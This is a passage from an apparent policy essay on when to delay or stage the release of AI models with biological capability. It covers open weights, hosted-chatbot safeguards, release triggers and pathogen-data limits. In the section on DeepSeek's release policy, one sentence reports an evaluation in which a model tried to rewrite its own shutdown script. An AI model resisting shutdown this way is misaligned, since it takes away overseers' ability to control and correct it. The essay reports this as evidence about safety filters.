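A delay can still be worthwhile when *q* is 1, if people use the time to improve defences. Suppose that the harm begins a year after a dangerous model becomes public, whoever publishes it. If the laboratory waits and a competitor publishes at the end of the year, defenders have an extra year to prepare. If they use it to reduce the expected harm by a share *d*, waiting is worth:

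40 − 25(1 − *d*) = 15 + 25*d*

This is more than the 25 from publishing now if *d* is above 40 per cent. A smaller improvement can still help when a competitor's release is likely but not certain. If the extra year reduces the harm by 20 per cent, the limit on *q* rises from about 0.57 to about 0.72.

Reducing the harm by 40 per cent in one year would be difficult. Vaccine developers produced the first COVID-19 vaccines in about a year, but they knew which virus they were fighting. Better detection, stocks of protective equipment and screening of DNA orders would help against many pathogens, so they are a more plausible use of the year when nobody yet knows which one to prepare for.

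This benefit is an ordinary gain from delay, not part of quasi-option value, and it depends on someone doing the defensive work. A developer that justifies a delay in this way should be able to name the defensive project, its funder and what it will complete before the delay ends. If the project would finish at the same time without the delay, and the harm would not begin before then, the delay does not provide this benefit.

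### When only use can teach

Some dangers may appear only when many people use a model in ways its developer did not expect. Graham-Tomasi notes that the usual results on quasi-option value are undermined when the amount learned depends on development. If the laboratory could learn about its model only by publishing the weights, withholding them would be worth 15 and publishing them 25, so it should publish now unless it has another reason to withhold them.

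That argument is often hasty, because there may be a reversible way to get the same information. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, address climate sceptics who want to postpone action until scientists know what causes warming. They show that cutting emissions helps to reveal the cause through the climate's response. Raising emissions would also be informative, but it is the worse experiment because people cannot reverse it.

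Managed access is a comparable experiment for AI. Suppose private tests would catch 30 per cent of dangerous models, and a year of monitored use would raise that to 60 per cent. Keeping the model in storage is then worth at most 15 + 23 × 0.3, or 21.9, before subtracting the benefits that users lose. Managed access is worth 15 + 23 × 0.6, or 28.8, which is more than the 25 from publishing. As in the base example, this leaves out any harm during the year of access. If the expected loss from that harm were more than 3.8, publishing would be better than managed access in this calculation.

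A developer that only hosts its model cannot learn everything that people would do to downloaded weights. It can try many modifications itself, although it will not think of all of them. It can also study what people have done with similar models that are already public, without making a new irreversible commitment.

To tell whether the objection applies, an analyst can list the observations that would change the decision and note whether each requires testing, hosted access for users or public release of the weights. If nearly all require public release, holding the model back will yield little information. If most require only hosted access, the objection is a reason to offer managed access instead of storing the model, but not to publish the weights.

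### When nobody would act on the findings

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish three kinds of planner. The first expects to learn and allows for it from the start. The second ignores future learning when making today's choice but uses new information when it arrives. The third fixes every later decision today. In the base example, only the first holds back the weights. The other two publish at once, which leaves them no later decision that new information could improve.

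The opposite failure is to wait for evidence and then disregard it. A laboratory may already have promised investors a publication date, or a minister may have decided to keep a restriction whatever the tests find. The delay then still has drawbacks, but the evidence does not improve the decision.

Warning signs include a fixed publication date, a test that finishes after that date, and managers who cannot name a result that would change their minds. Past behaviour is better evidence than a promise, so if an organisation has never changed a release because of a safety test, an analyst should assume a low chance that it will do so now. The organisation can best address this doubt by committing to how it will act on the results before they arrive, preferably in a way that outsiders can check.

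These problems compound one another. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, *q* the chance that someone else publishes an equally dangerous model, and *u* the chance that the laboratory acts on a bad result. If the three are independent and the tests raise no false alarms, quasi-option value is:

23 × *s* × (1 − *q*) × *u*

With tests that catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, a 30 per cent chance of release by others (*q*) and an 80 per cent chance that the laboratory acts, this comes to about 10.3. Waiting would be clearly better if only one of these figures were imperfect. With all three, it is only 0.3 better than publishing now, and raising *q* to 33 per cent is enough to make publishing now the better choice.

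## Setting the pace of release and the triggers for changing course

The laboratory in the example makes one decision about one model, but governments face a succession of models, and a developer that hosts a model can admit users gradually. Both therefore have to decide how fast to proceed and what evidence would make them speed up or slow down.

### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

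Let μ be the estimated probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), by Bayes' rule. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent and set λ at 5 per cent a year, so μ takes about 16 years without a disaster to fall to 10 per cent.

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, gₒ and gₙ their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. After a disaster, the sector has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and the yearly damage is δ times N. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, as in their numerical example, a planner should switch a sector when:

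N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster occurs and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Sectors with the least potential for damage therefore switch first. The others follow as μ falls and the new technology's output advantage grows.

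In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The formula gives these shares of sectors using the new technology along the way:

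| Year | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology gets its first users after about 9 years instead of 18 because it overtakes the old one sooner. It then spreads more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A sector that cannot switch back suffers that damage for ever, whereas waiting another year loses only that year's extra output. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, yearly damage that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is 500.

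This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If better defences ended it after 20 years, the two present values would be about 17 and 20, and there would be much less reason to adopt the faster technology more slowly. Detection and vaccines will probably make today's biological models less dangerous over time, so the 60-year figure is a poor guide to them. In the abstract of the version published a year later, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state that the result requires large damages proportional to the technology's productivity.

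Acemoglu and Lensman's advice about the order of adoption is more useful here. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the most harmful sectors may be the ones where firms have least to lose. They show that a government can improve on this by letting firms in the less dangerous sectors choose when to adopt and making the others wait until a set date. The equivalent for an AI model is to restrict only its most dangerous abilities.

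### When the danger depends on access

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that the chance of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. They also defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That is plausible for some harms but fits deliberate misuse poorly, because attackers cannot use a model to plan an attack until they have access to it.

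Suppose instead that the yearly rate is proportional to the share of potential users who have access. If 1 per cent have access, μ takes about 1,600 quiet years to fall from 20 to 10 per cent. A quiet period under a tight restriction therefore gives the planner almost no reason to loosen it, so the planner has to rely on tests instead. However, the restriction also prevents some disasters, a benefit the original model leaves out.

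Once a model's weights are published, the danger of biological misuse hardly depends on how many sectors adopt the model. One download may be enough for an attacker, so the danger could reach nearly its full level on the day of publication, even if hospitals and companies adopt the model slowly. A policy that slowed adoption across the economy would then lose much of the benefit and leave most of the danger. To reduce misuse, a government has to control how fast people gain access to the dangerous abilities.

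### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that a regulator may learn nothing by waiting if the harms appear only in real use. In his two-period model, the probability of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of the economy that adopts it in the first period. He compares this with "lab learning", which does not require adoption.

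Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 5. The second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. The table shows how far the planner should adopt the technology in the first period at each estimated chance of harm. The figures come directly from Gans's payoffs because the draft's formula for the reversible case has a sign error.

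| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Fully, below 20% | Fully, below 20% |
| Perfect laboratory tests | Fully, below 20% | Fully, below 12% |
| Use | Fully, below 32% | Fully, below 12%; partly, from 12% to 23% |

If adoption is reversible and the planner can learn only from use, the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one more willing to adopt. At 20 per cent, a planner who could learn nothing would be indifferent between adopting and not adopting, while one who learns from use should adopt in half of the economy.

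In this model, the planner learns by seeing the damage. Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to by cutting back on AI use. Cutting back does not undo an epidemic, so his case for speed applies to biology only where use produces warnings before anyone is hurt, such as the attempts to evade Anthropic's controls.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In the paper's model, each additional tester adds less to the chance of learning enough to decide. For example, if that chance rises with the square root of the number of testers and reaches 100 per cent at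 10,000, it is 50 per cent with 2,500 testers and 10 per cent with 100.

They prefer this to taxing the harm, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual damage, so the tax hardly deters it. The regulator would have to adjust a tax on expected damage to each developer's beliefs, which would give developers a reason to misreport them. Limited liability further weakens a tax on actual damage, because an epidemic could cost far more than a company can pay.

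Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should allow or forbid it on present expectations, without a trial. That overlooks the fact that a developer can run a trial on a hosted version before publishing a model's weights. Their example of a real trial is Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026. When they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks.

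The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which fits fraud or misinformation better than biology, where one malicious user could be enough to cause severe harm. Vetting the testers reduces that danger, but a trial with honest scientists reveals less about what an attacker would do.

### A speed limit that adjusts

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale back down. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting, and some side effects become visible only after enough of both. The regulator knows at most as much as the firm. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

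Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go faster. Within that limit, the firm chooses its own pace and pays no tax. The limit rises or stays the same as new information arrives.

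The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee society more than it would get by following the regulator's own path, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator does not. Second, it shows that the cap guarantees at least that much, because a firm that is keener on risk than society will stay below the cap only if it has a reason that would also persuade society.

To illustrate this with the laboratory's figures, suppose a company would receive the whole later benefit of 40 from publishing its weights but bear only a tenth of the harm of 500. It would publish unless it put the chance of danger above 80 per cent, although the expected harm to society exceeds the benefit once that chance is above 8 per cent. If the regulator's estimate is 5 per cent, the cap allows publication. If the company then learns privately that the chance is 90 per cent, it will hold back, which saves society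 an expected loss of 410. If the regulator's estimate is 10 per cent, the cap forbids publication, because a company with no better information would publish at an expected loss to society of 10.

The guarantee is modest, however, because the company will still publish if it privately learns that the chance is 20 per cent. The expected loss to society is then 60, and the regulator will not know. The model has only one firm, so it does not cover a foreign competitor outside the regulator's reach. A cap also cannot speed up a developer that is too cautious, such as one that worries more about lawsuits than about the patients who need its vaccine.

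Among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to replace a rule can change its behaviour to influence the new one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo then allow for mitigation, in which a dangerous technology may become safe while people develop vaccines, safety methods or better institutions. This becomes less likely as the technology's scale grows. An adaptive speed limit is still best, but the regulator has to recalculate it to include the value of extra time for mitigation.

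Suppose, for example, that a year of defensive work has a 20 per cent chance of removing the danger from the laboratory's model, provided that the weights are still private. If the tests catch a share *s* of dangerous models, holding for a year is worth:

0.96 × 40 − 0.04 × (1 − *s*) × 460 = 20 + 18.4*s*

This exceeds the 25 from publishing now if the tests catch at least about 27 per cent of dangerous models. Without the defensive work, they would have to catch about 43 per cent. Defensive work can therefore justify a slower pace even when the tests are poor.

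Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be or who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models was premature in hindsight, partly because people have learned so much from scaling since then.

### Staged access and expiry dates

A developer can limit the pace of release by opening access in stages. It might start with private tests, then admit vetted users, then open the hosted model to everyone, and publish the weights last, if at all. It can reverse every stage except publication, so it should demand the strongest evidence before that step. Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next, so that the developer doesn't advance on a timetable alone.

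Governments can build reconsideration into a law. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause requires them to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force if they do nothing, so the choice between the two matters mainly when lawmakers fail to act.

Suppose a government requires the laboratory to hold its weights for a year of perfect tests, and there is a 10 per cent chance that lawmakers will then do nothing, whatever the results. If they do nothing, the hold would continue under a review clause, but under a sunset clause it would lapse and the laboratory would publish the weights.

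| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value with a review clause | Value with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.2 | 35.7 |
| 20% | 28.8 | 22.8 |

The two clauses are equally good at 8 per cent, the point at which the laboratory would stop publishing if it had no further evidence. A sunset clause is therefore better for a rule that the government would drop if it learned nothing more, and a review clause is better for one it would keep.

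Another weakness of a sunset clause on a publication ban is that a single day without the ban is long enough to publish. Lawmakers could allow a limited number of short automatic extensions if the tests are unfinished. An expiry date does not guarantee careful reconsideration, as the US Congress showed by repeatedly renewing temporary surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act.

Gans suggests funding several approaches to building AI, even if one dominates the market, as another way to keep choices open. If the dominant approach turned out to be harmful, a regulator could steer developers towards an alternative that already worked.

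### Radical optionality

A government that keeps its options open still needs people and information to use them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) therefore propose that governments avoid restrictive AI rules for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Rinehart also wanted regulators to hold their authority in reserve, but Winter and Bullock emphasize preparing to use it much more than he did.

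They start from four assumptions. AI might, within ten years, bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain. Some government oversight is inevitable because AI would have major military uses. The necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that starts hiring only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

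Their proposals include mandatory reporting to government, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay for technical staff. They argue that these measures would hardly slow innovation. For example, a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order on AI.

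Reporting duties also address the main weakness of the speed limit, which is that the regulator may know less than the company. Suppose the regulator estimates the danger at 5 per cent because there is a one in four chance that the company's own tests will show a danger of 20 per cent, and a three in four chance that they will rule it out. A company that bears a tenth of the harm would publish in either case, giving an expected later value of 15. If it has to report the results and the regulator can stop publication, the expected value is 30 (0.75 × 40).

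Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update easily. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its advanced R1 system. Changing the bill's threshold would have required new legislation, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster.

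They apply the same reasoning against deregulation that is hard to reverse. A promise to leave AI unregulated can be as hard to undo as a regulation. For example, a 2025 budget bill in the US Congress included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Had it passed, Congress would probably not have lifted the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones, because it seldom passes legislation.

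The weakest part of the essay is Winter and Bullock's argument that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount because even a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would be worth it. That reasoning would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping. Governments also have to choose between uses of the same money and staff, and for biological risk, some of those resources might do more good in vaccine development or disease surveillance.

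Supporters of immediate restrictions say that governments should act before dangerous systems exist, either as a precaution or on the basis of forecasts. Winter and Bullock reply that governments predict technology badly. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They add that a ban on advanced AI has no realistic chance of passing soon, so its supporters should back capacity-building in the meantime.

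That answer is good for hosted models, since a well-prepared government can order a company to switch one off, but much weaker for open weights. The essay's proposals for securing weights address theft, not deliberate publication. If a dangerous release is likely before the new institutions are ready, a narrow, temporary limit on publication could preserve more choices than it removes.

Other critics fear that regulators will look for reasons to use the new powers, or that a government will turn them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers because they think the US government appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. They prefer measures such as model testing, which are harder to use against citizens. In a shorter article in July, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities.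 Leaving out emergency powers reduces the danger of abuse, but it could leave a government unable to stop a dangerous publication in time.

Governments can also lose expert capacity, and because dismissed experts may take years to replace, cutting their teams is partly irreversible. One reader of Bullock's article argued that a recent Supreme Court ruling had made it very difficult to build an expert staff at the Federal Trade Commission, because it lets the president dismiss the commission's members at will. In biodefence, the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work years after cutting the departments responsible. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls for restoring the White House's own capacity.

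Another reader observed that deciding when to use the capacity is the harder problem. A government can make part of that decision in advance by choosing triggers.

### Agreeing on triggers and actions

In 2023, the H5N1 bird flu virus infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the US government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Raj Panjabi, who led the White House's biosecurity work at the time, recalls in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026) that the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once.

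Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise in cases. Because they had agreed on a trigger, they avoided overreacting and knew what would require immediate action.

He wants governments to do the same for AI and biology, by pairing each observable trigger with an action agreed beforehand. He proposes three:

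| Trigger | Measure that Panjabi pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and means of tracing their output |
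| Evidence shows that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines expand their screening |

Each of these triggers concerns the step from written knowledge to physical work, not merely a dangerous answer from a chatbot. Panjabi thinks the remaining barriers are at that step, where governments can still strengthen them.

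His measures, however, also help to detect the trigger. Nobody can recognise an AI-generated sequence by its watermark unless the developer added one beforehand, and independent tests may be the first evidence that novices can do expert work. Governments should therefore adopt these measures now and agree separately on how to respond when a trigger occurs. After the first trigger, for example, developers could restrict the relevant ability to vetted users and postpone publishing the weights of any model that has it.

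### Why triggers fail

Some triggers come too late. For an action to work, it must take effect before the loss becomes irreversible:

Warning time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Suppose the trigger is a closed model acquiring a dangerous ability, and the response is a ban on publishing the weights of models with the same ability. If evaluators need three months to confirm the ability and legislators then need eight months to pass the ban, it takes effect after 11 months. With open models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, an open equivalent may already be available by then. If legislators pass the ban in advance and it takes effect on confirmation, the delay is three months. An AI-enabled epidemic would be the clearest trigger, but acting then would be too late to prevent the loss that matters most.

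Vague triggers fail because people can argue about whether they have occurred. Panjabi does not say how large a reduction in hands-on experience counts as "substantially", or who decides. The laboratory should withhold the weights once the chance of danger exceeds 8 per cent, so it could set a better trigger by choosing a result that would raise its estimate above that level. In the survey of forecasters, a trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, against 5 per cent without it, would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about 12 per cent. That result could serve as a trigger if the laboratory names in advance who will run the trial and on which models. A precise figure can still go out of date, as the one in SB 1047 did, so it needs regular review.

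Other triggers have no action attached. Panjabi reports that Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen when it did. He finds a similar gap in the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in October. The accord calls for monitoring and independent assessments but largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

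If triggers can only tighten the rules, restrictions will accumulate even when the evidence is reassuring. A government that restricts publication after an alarming trial should therefore say what would end the restriction, such as proof that DNA suppliers reliably screen orders, or a large enough repeat trial of the same models showing no meaningful uplift.

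## Applying the method to four decisions

Governments and companies face real decisions like the one in the imaginary laboratory example. Four of them concern publishing model weights, adding safeguards to hosted chatbots, restricting data on dangerous viruses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. For each, an analyst has to ask which consequences are irreversible, what would be lost by waiting, what people will learn and when, and whether it will still be possible to choose later.

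### Publishing models with biological capability

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. On 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open-weight models then available. NTIA had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be.

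NTIA's reasoning was similar to quasi-option value, though it did not use the term. It wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models while gathering evidence. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and prepare possible responses. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open models gaining it. A restriction works best before an open model has the ability, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

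NTIA's argument that a ban would limit the gathering of evidence is weaker, because it applies only to evidence that requires public weights. NTIA also recommended audits of closed models, whose abilities show what open models will soon be able to do, and these audits don't require anyone to publish anything. Its recommendation against a ban was still sound for 2024, when open models seemed to add little to the danger.

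The option to restrict later was less secure. NTIA admitted that the government did not have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them. Its report came out nine months after Biden's order. Open models trail closed ones by roughly 6 to 12 months, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber abilities. By the time a second study at NTIA's pace was finished, open models could therefore have the abilities that closed models had when it began.

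The Trump administration has since encouraged open weights, notably in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers who take part give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials judge whether a model qualifies by its cyber abilities, so the review could miss one that is dangerous only in biology.

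The review also leaves out open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the White House had defined the covered models as closed-source. The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI executives they were considering an extension to open weights. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns. If the exemption stands, the government will examine only models that a company could still switch off. An argument from irreversibility would instead give priority to open models, because nobody could recall them after release.

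Some American officials reportedly considered a different measure, a ban on US companies using Chinese open models. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that his company had never advocated banning open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. By October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found narrower measures such as procurement bans but no general prohibition. A ban on business use would do little about biological misuse, because an attacker could still download the weights. Companies would obey the ban and lose access to cheap models. Lower cost is one reason the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight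 AI models*.

Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so decisions made in China matter at least as much. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged in August that the Chinese government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b to run more safety tests. It trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk, and published the weights on 5 August. The delay lasted only a few weeks. In the laboratory example, a month's delay is worthwhile if the tests catch about 4 per cent of dangerous models and raise no false alarms.

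DeepSeek published a more general policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe its three tiers. The company assigns a tier for each of four kinds of risk, one of which is chemical and biological.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
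|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against critical risk limits, mitigation, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

These tiers fit the theory well. Publishing an L1 model closes off few options, because people can already download a stronger one. DeepSeek also approves hosting and publication separately. Before publication, it tests every model without the safety filters that run on its servers, because downloaded weights come without them. In an outside evaluation in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them, which suggests how much the filters can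 matter.

The weakness is that the standard of comparison moves. If another developer publishes a stronger model, a model that DeepSeek had withheld as L3 could become L1, even though nobody has shown that it is safe. That makes sense for a single decision, since withholding the model would no longer preserve much. But a series of L2 releases, each slightly better than the last, could make open models much more capable without any single release looking like a large step.

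Outsiders will also find the policy hard to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. It separates the staff who evaluate models from those who release them, but its ethics committee includes people from the product and operations teams.

Monitoring is no longer enough by itself for the models of late 2026. A government should require a short test before a developer publishes a model that surpasses the best open ones in biology, and leave other releases alone. If the test in the laboratory example takes three months, catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, it is worthwhile unless the chance that somebody else will soon publish an equally dangerous model exceeds about 86 per cent. If evidence showed that the runway in biology had shrunk to a few weeks, the government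 would do better to put its effort into defences.

### Safeguards on hosted chatbots

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 defends against sophisticated non-state attackers who misuse the model or try to steal it.

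Anthropic's policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached a set capability threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it, so uncertainty was enough to trigger them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but the company decided to prepare the measures for models it expected to release soon. A developer that began this work only after a dangerous result would have to delay its launch or go ahead with weak safeguards.

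OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software. OpenAI treated the system as having "high" capability in biology under its own safety framework and added the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

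Both companies can loosen a filter as quickly as they can tighten it, so quasi-option value matters little to the choice. As with Dasgupta's fully reversible forest, the decision depends on the benefits and harms in the meantime, including harm from dangerous answers, which nobody can take back. Theft of the weights, by contrast, is as permanent as publishing them, so better security preserves the developer's option to keep the model private.

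The earlier example of managed access shows how sure a developer must be that a model is dangerous before using filters. The model brought benefits of 8 a year, including its value to vaccine developers, and an expected loss of 5. Filters that halved the loss but blocked 2 per cent of the useful work would save 2.5 and lose 0.16. If the model were instead so weak that the expected loss was only 0.1, the filters would save 0.05 and still lose 0.16. The developer should use them if it sees more than about a 4.5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

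In hindsight, the filters may have prevented little harm from Opus 4 itself, given Anthropic's later view of the model's abilities and the results of the Active Site trial. That does not make the decision wrong, because the precaution imposed little burden and the safeguards were ready when stronger models arrived.

The companies have since tightened some measures. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic's latest models restrict biological research questions that people could misuse. After the five cases it disclosed in September, the company also concluded that it needs to verify users through their accounts and institutions and to keep enough data to detect misuse. Honest scientists would lose some privacy as a result.

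Some of the newest measures apply to training. OpenAI said in November that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. Neither decision was specifically about biology.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened other commitments. Shortly before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. This exception is significant because theft is the part of the risk that nobody can reverse. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a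 high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken that commitment, since it had never determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3. A drawback of precautionary activation is that a company can adopt the protections for a level while leaving it unclear whether its other promises about that level apply.

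Both companies were right to act before they were sure. However, their safeguards will last only as long as they choose to keep them, and a competitor whose models refuse less gives them a reason to drop them. The judgement would also change if the filters blocked too much legitimate work. In the example, filters that halve the loss are no longer worthwhile if they block more than about 31 per cent of useful work. SecureBio saw higher refusal rates than that on difficult biology benchmarks, but those questions are much closer to dangerous topics than most scientists' daily work.

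### Data that link virus genetics to traits

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., 2026), published in Science, proposes limiting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The most worrying data connect a virus's genetics with traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. A model trained on them might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would sort data sets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, similar to laboratory safety levels, with more controls at each successive level. They want almost all biological data to stay open.

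Some developers already voluntarily leave such data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, and EvolutionaryScale trained a version of ESM3 without viral proteins. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu, a supporter of the proposal, says that developers make their best guess because no expert-backed guidance yet identifies which data pose meaningful risks.

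If a developer publishes the weights and the missing data are public, anyone with enough skill can reverse this precaution by training the model on those data. Researchers have found that doing so restores some of the missing ability. Exclusion therefore protects an open model only as long as the data are hard to get. It is more durable for a hosted model, because the weights stay private.

A published data set is as hard to recall as published weights, and it may stay useful for longer, because good measurements can help train every later model, including those that make current models obsolete. New restrictions can do little about data already online, so they are mostly useful for results that scientists have not yet published. A funder that withholds those results can still publish them next year.

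Researchers object that restrictions would slow science. Owens reports a partial answer from Guerra, who led RAND's study of safeguards. Guerra wants large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the most easily misused data. Pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already keep much of their data private, so biologists have long worked with restricted data. But whole fields rely on public data sets, while a company's private data are seldom essential to its competitors' research.

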